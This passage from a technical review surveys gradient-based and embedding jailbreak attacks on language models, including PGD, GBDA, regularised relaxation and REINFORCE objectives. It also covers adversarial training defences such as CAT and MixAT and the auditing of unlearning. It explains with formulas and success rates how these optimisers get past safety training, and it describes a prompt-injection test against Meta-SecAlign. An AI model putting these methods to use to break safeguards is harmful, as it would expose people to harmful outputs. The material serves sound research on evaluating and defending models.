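Here s_j is the weight of token *j* after the gradient step, and ψ is the number that makes the new weights sum to one. Suppose the weights for "cat", "dog" and "rain" are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the gradient step changes them to (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). Then ψ is 0.2, and the projection gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

This subtraction sets most weights to exactly zero. When the gradient step raises a few weights, subtracting ψ removes the excess and sets any weight smaller than ψ to zero. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most weights are tiny, so one step can remove a large part of the vocabulary. GBDA's softmax, by contrast, gives every token some weight. In one example attack on Falcon-7B-Instruct, PGD reduced the number of tokens with any weight from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

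Step 4 measures how spread out the remaining weights are with the Gini index:

G = 1 − Σ_j p_j²

The index is 0 for a single token, 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32 for an 80/20 mixture of two tokens, and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two. For a given set of tokens, mixtures with the same index lie at the same distance from the equal mixture, so PGD can lower the index by moving the weights directly away from the equal mixture. For example, if the limit is 0.32, a 60/40 mixture, with an index of 0.48, becomes an 80/20 mixture. With more than two tokens, this move can make some weights negative, in which case PGD repeats step 3. The index may then still be above the limit after one round, but repeated rounds eventually bring it down to the limit.

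The published pseudocode for step 4 has its comparison reversed. As written, it leaves evenly spread mixtures alone and spreads out the concentrated ones. The paper's explanation makes clear that the opposite was intended.

The earlier example with tokens A, B and C shows what the limit and the check in step 5 can achieve. The tokens have losses of 16, 4 and 256, but a mixture of 80% A and 20% C has a loss of 0. A limit of 0.095 rules out this mixture by requiring A to have at least 95% of the weight in any mixture with C. The 95/5 mixture has a loss of 9, which is closer to the loss of 16 that A has as actual text. However, the limit doesn't direct the search towards B, the token with the lowest loss.

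The check in step 5 can still save B. Suppose there is no entropy limit and the search starts at B. With small enough steps, gradient descent moves from B to the 80/20 mixture of A and C, where A has the largest weight. An attack that converted only at the end would return A, but PGD has already tested B and saved it.

Geisler and colleagues also let the suffix length vary. They give each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model's attention layers use the token there, so the optimiser can add or remove a token gradually. If the search goes too long without finding better text, it restarts from the best text so far.

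### One minute per request

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on harmful requests to Vicuna 1.3 7B, with 60 seconds per request. They judged success with a list of refusal phrases:

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

The 60 seconds is an average per request. PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel for 25 minutes, and Geisler and colleagues divided the total time by 25. Graphics cards process large batches efficiently, so an attacker with only one request would probably need more than a minute to get the same result.

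PGD reportedly matched GCG's results with up to ten times less computing time. The two methods differ by much less than that in their success rates after a minute and in the amount of arithmetic they do. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, one PGD update takes as much as about four forward passes, including the check of the real text. PGD's 1,700 or so updates are then equivalent to about 6,800 forward passes. GCG completed only about 18 steps, but it evaluated 256 candidates in each, so its total is equivalent to about 4,700 forward passes.

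The comparison favoured PGD in some ways. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 configurations of PGD on 50 of the 100 test requests, and describe no similar tuning for GCG. They also halved GCG's usual number of candidates because memory was limited. Even so, PGD did far better than the continuous attacks of 2023, which had almost never worked on chat models.

### Why did GBDA succeed ten times as often as before?

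Zou and colleagues had measured a success rate of only 4% for GBDA on harmful requests to Vicuna-7B. Tuning is one possible reason for the rise to 40%. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA, half of them with an annealing schedule from other work. GBDA's original settings were meant for small classifiers, so they could probably be improved.

A larger budget is a less likely reason, because GBDA made only about 1,760 updates in the newer 60-second runs, while Zou and colleagues had given it 8,000 in total, split into 500 from each of 16 starting points. However, the newer runs were individually longer, and a single long run may get further than many short ones.

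The 40% is hard to interpret because any reply without a listed phrase counted as a success. Geisler and colleagues write that GBDA barely gave the target reply a meaningful probability, so many of the replies counted as successes must have begun differently. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) similarly describes GBDA as having limited ability to force a specific opening, because converting the mixtures to tokens loses precision.

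Checking replies against a list of phrases can overstate how often attacks succeed. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, sent harmful requests without a suffix to another model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. A phrase check counted 39% of the requests as successful, but two models trained to recognise harmful content found no harmful replies among them.

Geisler and colleagues took their phrase check from Zou and colleagues, so if the same check produced the 4%, judging can't explain the difference between the two results. With that check, GBDA's 40% would still overstate how much harmful content it obtained. Vicuna may also have answered some of the requests without the suffix, since in *HarmBench* plain requests to it succeeded more often than requests with a GBDA suffix. Neither comparison of GBDA on Vicuna includes the plain requests, and the two teams may have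 used different versions of the model, so we can't tell how much tuning contributed.

### Which part of PGD made the difference?

Geisler and colleagues removed parts of PGD and measured the mean loss on Vicuna, with its standard error:

| Version of PGD | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| Fixed length, no entropy limit | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| Variable length, no entropy limit | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| Variable length and entropy limit | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

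The entropy limit lowered the loss by 0.007. If the measurements were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.013, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between the top and bottom rows, 0.014, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.017. All three versions probably attacked the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison might have given a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report one.

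The simplest version of PGD already had a very low loss, and Geisler and colleagues credit the choice of relaxation for most of PGD's advantage over GBDA. This is plausible, because projection onto the simplex removes tokens completely while softmax never does. But the simplest version also differs from GBDA in having no random noise, and it may have kept the restarts and the repeated checks of real text, which the test didn't remove. The test therefore shows that PGD can work without the entropy limit, but not that the simplex projection alone explains its success.

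PGD didn't eliminate the projection gap either. Geisler and colleagues note that PGD sometimes needs many updates to find better text, and that working text is much harder to find than working mixtures of tokens.

### Pulling free vectors towards the average

Another team went back to free vectors and a single projection at the end. Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, added a penalty to the loss:

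L′ = L + (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here eᵢ is the vector at position *i*, ē is the average of all the token embeddings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, each update also pulls the vectors towards the average. In practice they used weight decay, a standard option in training software that shrinks every number slightly at each step, which has almost the same effect because the average embedding is close to zero. After 250 steps, they replaced each vector with its nearest token.

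The stated reason for the penalty is that token embeddings cluster around their average, so a vector near the average should also be near real tokens. But embeddings can average close to zero without clustering there. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for example, average to (0, 0), and neither is near it. Typical tokens in real models are also far apart. The penalty more likely helps by keeping the optimised vectors from moving very far from all the tokens.

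In the team's own test, on 50 harmful requests from each of four collections, adding the weight-decay penalty raised the attack's success rate from 17.5% to 36% on Vicuna and from 26.5% to 34.5% on Llama 2. Schwinn and colleagues' free-vector attack, with the same final projection, reached only 5% on Llama 2. Most of the improvement on that model therefore came from something other than the penalty, perhaps the optimiser, the changing learning rate or the limit on the size of the gradients.

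### Multiplying the weights

In the following year, members of the same team returned to mixtures. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient:

p_j ← p_j · exp(−η g_j) / z

Here g_j is the gradient for token *j*, η is the learning rate, and *z* is the sum of all the multiplied weights. The factors are positive, and dividing by *z* makes the weights sum to one, so the result is always on the simplex.

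To compare this update with PGD's, we can start both from the same weights, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with gradients of (−4, −1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1. PGD subtracts and projects, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies the weights by 1.49, 1.11 and 0.82, then divides them by their sum, which gives about (0.59, 0.35, 0.06). "Rain" loses weight but remains in the mixture. A weight that starts above zero never becomes exactly zero, however many times the update is repeated.

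Staying on the simplex doesn't close the projection gap. Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, but it may converge to a mixture of tokens. Their proof also doesn't cover the version they used, which adds the Adam optimiser.

They deal with the gap in two other ways. Like PGD, their attack tests the real text after every update and keeps the best. They also add two terms to the loss. One is based on entropy. The other, the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, falls as one token becomes dominant. As published, the entropy term has the wrong sign for this purpose, because it rewards more spread-out mixtures. The largest weights still rose after they added both terms, probably because of the logarithm term.

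Biswas and colleagues report that the conversion error remained large even with PGD's entropy limit. But PGD's code wasn't public and they wrote their own version, so this may not be true of the original.

The two papers give identical results for the older attacks, which suggests that they share the same runs, so we can put their new methods side by side. The figures are the shares of 200 requests that produced a reply which one model judged harmful and another scored as considerably so:

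| Model | GCG | PGD | Free vectors, nearest tokens | Exponentiated gradient descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 48.0% |
| Falcon 7B | 45.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| MPT 7B | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |

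Regularised relaxation, the older of the two new methods, did better than exponentiated gradient descent on every model except Falcon. Biswas and colleagues don't include it in their comparison.

PGD probably scored low mainly because every method was limited to 250 updates. When its developers later ran it for 5,000 updates on the same version of Vicuna, it succeeded on 87% of requests, according to the *HarmBench* judge. They also had it optimise 50 tokens instead of 20.

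Some of the successes may have little to do with the suffixes. The suffixes that Jacob Chacko and colleagues made for Llama 2 succeeded on 35% of requests when tried on Mistral, a higher rate than on Llama 2 itself. Mistral may answer many harmful requests regardless of the suffix. The papers report no results for the requests without suffixes, which would show whether this is so.

*Claudini* tested regularised relaxation on random target strings, which a model won't produce by accident. The method's average loss was 16.48, well above even GBDA and PEZ, which were at about 11. On Llama-2-7B, its loss was 13.53, worse than giving every token equal probability. The method never tests its text during the search, so nothing steers it away from vectors whose nearest tokens work badly. Its good results on harmful requests don't show that it can control what a model writes.

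### Lowering the temperature

GBDA's noisy mixtures can also work better with a different temperature schedule. Cakar and colleagues start at a high temperature, where the optimiser can blend many tokens, and lower it until each mixture is almost a single token. One of their schedules falls from 2.5 to 0.01 in three stages. They call the method Soft-GCG, although, unlike GCG, it searches over mixtures and doesn't swap tokens.

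They also experimented with a loss that, for each target token, stays above zero until that token's score exceeds every other token's by at least 5. A mixture that meets this condition has some room for error, so the target may still score highest after conversion has damaged the scores.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes for 2,000 steps, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and had a higher success rate. Finishing with some GCG steps brought no further benefit, which may mean that little was lost in conversion. Both the success rate and this inference are less certain than the speed, because the team measured success with a phrase check. In another of their experiments on the same model, GCG suffixes scored 76% on such a check, but the *HarmBench* judge found no harmful replies.

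On Google's Gemma 3 models, Soft-GCG's phrase-check score fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 100%, but its replies had become incoherent. Differences in safety training might explain the decline, but vocabulary size can't, because all four models have the same vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

### A better target than a fixed opening

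An attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser if the loss measures the wrong thing. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which Gemma 1.1 7B began its response with the target words more than 60% of the time and then didn't do what the attacker wanted. This problem is separate from the projection gap and also affects token search.

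Their alternative is to maximise the average score that a judge gives the model's replies. The judge is another language model, and each score *R* lies between 0 and 1. The attack samples several replies *y*ᵢ to the current prompt *x* and estimates which way to change the prompt:

Σᵢ (R(yᵢ) − bᵢ) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here bᵢ is the average score of the other replies. This estimate comes from REINFORCE, an established reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE usually changes a model's weights, but here only the prompt changes.

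Suppose the attacker wants replies in German, and the judge gives three replies scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other two scores, so the weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. The update makes the German reply more likely, whatever words it starts with, and the other two less likely.

Early in an attack on a chat model, almost every reply is a refusal, so sampling alone would give little guidance. The attack therefore uses up to four replies at each step: the usual fixed opening, a random sample, the greedy reply (which the model produces by always picking the most probable token), and the most likely harmful reply found so far. In tests with GCG on Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 35% with the fixed opening alone and 34% with a longer opening plus the random sample. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised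 it to 73%.

They tested the new objective with both GCG and PGD on 200 requests from *HarmBench*:

| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

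With the fixed opening, PGD did much better than GCG on Llama 3 but worse on Llama 2. This comparison isn't fair, because PGD had more tokens to optimise and the two methods did different amounts of computation. Comparing objectives within each method is fairer, because the rest of the attack stayed mostly the same. On Llama 2, the new objective added 24 percentage points to GCG but only 5 to PGD, so PGD's main difficulty on that model may have been finding good text rather than the choice of target.

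The GCG attack's search used the same judge as the final evaluation, so some suffixes may have exploited the judge's mistakes. A random selection of replies showed no systematic problem. PGD's search used a different judge, and its results also improved on every model.

The objective can matter more than the gradient. On Llama 3, a version of GCG that proposed swaps at random, rather than using the gradient, and chose between them with the new objective did much better than ordinary GCG. The new objective also raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% against a Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when it starts to produce harmful content. The rate reached 50% on a selected set of requests when the attack started from harmful replies that the unprotected model had given.

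### Comparisons with harmless targets in 2026

PGD and GCG had almost the same average loss on *Claudini*'s random strings, though the results varied by model. PGD's loss was lower on Llama-2-7B (3.54 against 4.15) but higher on Gemma-7B (6.04 against 5.04).

ADC, another continuous method from 2024, gradually restricts its mixtures to fewer tokens. Its average loss, 4.47, was also close to GCG's, but its results varied more between models. Its loss was 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, far below GCG's 1.78, but 6.63 on Llama-2-7B. Automatic tuning on Qwen-2.5-7B improved its results there but raised its loss on Llama-2-7B to 10.89. Settings that suit one model can therefore make a continuous attack almost useless on another, which is another reason to be cautious about the poor scores of untuned methods.

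The lowest average loss in *Claudini* came from methods that an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed from existing attacks. One of the two methods that tied for the best result builds on ADC. It sums the losses of parallel runs so that their number doesn't affect the step size, and reduces part of the gradient as the gradient passes backwards through the model. Its average loss was 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned version of a published method. It beat ordinary GCG on all of the five models except Llama-2-7B.

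The agent's method also worked on a task it wasn't designed for. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. The researchers used hidden text to try to make it output "Hacked" instead of answering a harmless request. The method succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned version of a published method succeeded in 82%. Continuous optimisation can therefore produce working text even on a model ten times as large as those GBDA and PEZ failed on in 2023.

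The agent also tried a version of ADC that runs the model on rounded tokens but applies the gradient to the continuous weights, much as PEZ does with its vectors. On the development strings, this version had a loss of 11.90, while the best version without the change reached 0.12. The comparison is uneven because the agent tuned the better version far more, but the result is consistent with PEZ's poor results.

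The German-reply test in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* compares free vectors with token search. Both try to reproduce the internal activity that a steering vector for German causes, by minimising the squared difference at several layers. The study describes PEZ but gives no results for it. These are the shares of 30 prompts that got a German reply:

| Model and strength of the steering vector | Free vectors | Token search |
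|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, strength 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, strength 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strength 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

Free vectors did better in three of the four cases. In the fourth, Qwen3 at strength 2, they often caused empty replies, probably because they matched the target activity so closely that they reproduced an excessive push. The restriction to real tokens probably kept the suffix from doing the same.

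As with REINFORCE, the choice of loss made a large difference. Ordinary GCG, with a German sentence as its target string, got German replies to 36.7% of prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. Keeping the same token search but matching the activity of the stronger steering vector raised these rates to 86.7% and 96.7%.

The study also replaced each free vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity, but none of the resulting suffixes produced a German reply. Safety training cannot explain this failure, because the task involved no refusals, and neither can a lack of suitable text, because the token search had found suffixes that worked.

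## What are embedding attacks good for if they never return to text?

The projection gap protects a model only if users have to enter their input as text. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can attack the model with a soft prompt without converting it to text. Researchers also use soft prompts to train models to resist attacks and to test what a model might still do after safety training.

### Attacking models with open weights

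Schwinn and colleagues attacked Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 protected by the circuit-breaker defence. For each harmful request from *HarmBench*, they appended free vectors and optimised them for 200 steps, or 2,000 on the protected models, to make the model more likely to begin its reply affirmatively. They checked the model's reply at 20 points during each run and counted a success if any of the 20 replies was harmful.

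By this generous rule, the attack succeeded on every request to all five models, and also on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It averaged 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG. On the protected Llama 3, GCG and two other text attacks never succeeded.

A single set of vectors can also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set on half of the requests and tried it on the other half, where it succeeded 91.6% of the time on Llama 2 and over 96% on the two protected models. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 2 to remove its refusals. After 50 training steps, the fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the requests, a rate the vectors matched after 9 steps.

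The vectors also helped produce text attacks indirectly. Replacing them with their nearest tokens failed, as usual. But with the vectors in place, Llama 2 wrote text attacks when Schwinn and colleagues asked for them, which it normally refuses to do. With 200 of these prompts per request, the success rate was 43.6%.

### Training a model on harmful vectors

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to respond safely. Mazeika and colleagues trained their model R2D2 this way against GCG suffixes, which are slow to produce. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used embedding attacks instead. Its method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), alternates between two steps.

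The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for a harmful perturbation. It starts from a harmful request *x* and a harmful reply *y*⁻, and adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the request. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors to make the harmful reply more likely:

δ* = the δ that minimises −log p(y⁻ | E(x) + δ), with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here E(x) is the sequence of token embeddings for the request, and ε limits the length of each added vector.

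The outer step keeps the perturbation fixed and changes the weights to reduce

−log p(y⁺ | E(x) + δ*) + log p(y⁻ | E(x) + δ*) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The first term rewards a refusal, *y*⁺, and the second penalises the harmful reply. The third rewards a normal answer, *y*_u, to an ordinary request, *x*_u, because a model trained only on harmful requests may learn to refuse everything. The next inner step attacks the updated model.

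CAT needs little compute because each attack takes only ten gradient steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, or 20 passes in total. R2D2 ran only five steps of GCG at a time, but it tested 512 candidates at each step, for a total of 2,570 passes. Over a whole training run, CAT used about 234,000 passes and R2D2 about 166 million, roughly 700 times as many. Part of that difference comes from CAT's smaller batches and shorter training. The paper's main figure of 299 times is for CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary requests in training because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

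### Does resistance to vectors carry over to text?

The perturbations in CAT are small. For Mistral-7B, each could be at most 5% as long as an average token embedding, while the nearest other token is typically about a whole embedding length away. Nearest-token projection would therefore almost always return the original request, so the model practises on vectors that stand for no new text at all. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the training protected models against many text attacks. They tested 40 harmful requests with GCG and with PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. These are the results before and after CAT:

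| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Conversation score, out of 10 | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 | 97.5% → 95% |

The perturbations were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the published p-value implies that they calculated it from only four models.

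The protection against PAIR was much weaker. Attackers with access to the weights could still break every trained model using embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) can make a model much less useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) applied it to six models and tested six text attacks. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. But the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model also fell, from 91% to 16%. Vicuna's share fell from 77% to 37%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 91% to 77%. A model that gives poor answers may score well on safety simply because it can no longer carry out a harmful request.

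Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why the protection carries over. They prove an upper limit on the error that an attacker can cause by changing the inputs to a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. The limit falls as the perturbations used in training grow. However, the inputs in this model are continuous, so the proof doesn't cover attacks on text, where the attacker has to choose among discrete tokens.

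Based on this theory, they added a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. The penalty raised Vicuna's share of preferred answers from 37% to 65%, though slightly more attacks succeeded, and lowered Llama 3.1's share from 46% to 30%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, instead give more weight to the attacks that are hardest for a model to resist.

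### Why MixAT adds rewritten requests

PAIR may succeed against models trained with CAT because CAT covers only small perturbations of the harmful requests in its training data. PAIR rewrites a request with different tokens in different positions, and often at a different length, so no small perturbation of the original embeddings can produce the rewritten version.

*MIXAT* (2025) addresses this by changing where the perturbation starts. Its method, MixAT, has a language model rewrite harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies. In about half of the training batches, the inner step perturbs the embeddings of a rewritten request, and in the rest it perturbs those of the original. An alternative, DualAT, trains on rewritten requests and on perturbed originals but never perturbs a rewritten request.

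These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests. The fourth column gives the share of requests that at least one of six attacks, or the plain request, managed to break. The last column comes from a separate set of 250 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
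| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| DualAT | 20.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT protected the model against GCG but not against PAIR, and training on rewritten requests alone did the reverse. The same pattern appeared on Zephyr 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Embedding perturbations therefore seem to teach a model to resist odd tokens attached to a familiar request, but not to recognise that request when it is reworded.

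Across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at least one attack worked for 67.5% to 92.5% of requests after training with CAT, compared with 7.5% to 25% after MixAT. Some of this gain may come from MixAT's use of rewritten requests in training, since several of the test attacks also reword requests. But that can't explain all of it, because models trained with MixAT resisted PAIR far better than models trained on the rewritten requests alone.

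MixAT still made the model less useful. The trained Llama 3 refused most of the harmless requests in the test, and its conversation score fell from 7.3 to 5.6 out of 10, a larger drop than with CAT. Adding GCG suffixes to the training improved protection but increased the time needed on one graphics card from under two hours to almost 13, so the slow search for text again took most of the training time.

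### Finding knowledge or forcing an answer

Evaluators also use embedding attacks to check unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned one answered 3.6%. The attack aimed only to make the model begin with an affirmative phrase that didn't contain the answer. When all the questions shared one set of attack vectors, the unlearned model answered 30.9% of them correctly at least once.

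This comparison overstates how much the vectors recovered, because the attack had many attempts at each question and the original model had one. With no attack, sampling 100 varied responses to each question from the unlearned model found 27.8% of the correct answers, so repeated sampling alone could recover much of the knowledge.

The shared vectors did better than separate vectors for each question, and adding more vectors made the results worse. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the vectors become so specific to the target opening that the rest of the answer gets worse.

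An attack that includes the answer in its target has a more serious problem. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many free vectors it took to make a model give a specific answer about fictional authors. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never trained on the invented facts and 2.95 if it had. After unlearning by any of seven methods, it needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that had unlearned the facts from one that had never trained on them.

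Chen and colleagues also made models output random characters, which no model could have memorised. A single vector was enough for 150 characters. This is less surprising given how much information a vector can hold. A random string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536. The optimiser can in effect write the answer into the vector and use the model to read it out.

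Schwinn and colleagues' choice of target avoids the most direct form of this problem, since the optimiser never receives the answer. Another safeguard is to optimise one set of vectors on some questions and test it on others, because the vectors can't contain answers to questions they weren't optimised on. It would also help to run the same attack on a model that was never trained on the material. If that model's answers are equally good, the attack isn't recovering forgotten knowledge.

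### How good is the worst-case test?

For a model with open weights, a successful embedding attack demonstrates a real threat, since users can run the same attack. For a model that accepts only text, its meaning is less direct. Every prompt of *n* tokens is also a sequence of *n* vectors, so the lowest loss that any vectors can reach is at most the lowest loss that any text of that length can reach:

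min over vectors L(e) ≤ min over text L(x)

If even the best possible vectors fail to produce harmful output, no text of the same length can produce it. But finding vectors that succeed doesn't show whether any text would work too.

In practice, unlimited attacks succeed so reliably that their success rate is a poor measure of any particular defence. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that they essentially always beat every defence it tested. The researchers could compare defences only by restricting the attacker to a small part of each embedding, such as 112 of the 3,584 numbers in Gemma 2 9B. Without that restriction, the successful vectors had almost the same length and direction as the embeddings they started from. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), which also alters the embeddings of the request itself, had nearly the same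 success rate on all four models it attacked, so its results do little to rank them. Rival attacks varied much more.

A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because the optimiser may have missed a solution. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, compared Schwinn and colleagues' attack with an improved version of GCG and with a method that just adds random noise to the request's embeddings and tries again. These are the shares of 100 requests that produced at least one harmful reply:

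| Model | Plain request | Improved GCG | Optimised vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

An evaluator relying on the optimised vectors would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B resisted 42% of requests in the worst case, but noise broke all of them. On Mistral, the optimised vectors did worse than no attack. The noise had up to 160 tries per request and the other methods had 20, but the noise needed at most 16 on every model except Qwen2.5. Some of the requests that only noise broke were fairly mild, such as one for a program that recommends investments.

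The best argument for such tests comes from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Text attacks can only give a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, set by the best prompt found so far, so evaluators who want a margin of safety need a stronger attack.

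Che and colleagues tested this idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, nearly all of which they had trained to forget hazardous biology. They measured how much five text attacks and six attacks on model internals restored each model's score on biology questions. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. An embedding attack, even though it doesn't produce text, can therefore help predict which models a new text attack will break.

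Fine-tuning gave the cautious upper estimate. The better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker for a private text attack that the UK AI Security Institute contributed and most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. On nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them, the team found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack, but this may only reflect the small number of models. All the models in the study came from Llama 3 8B, so the relationship may differ in other model families.
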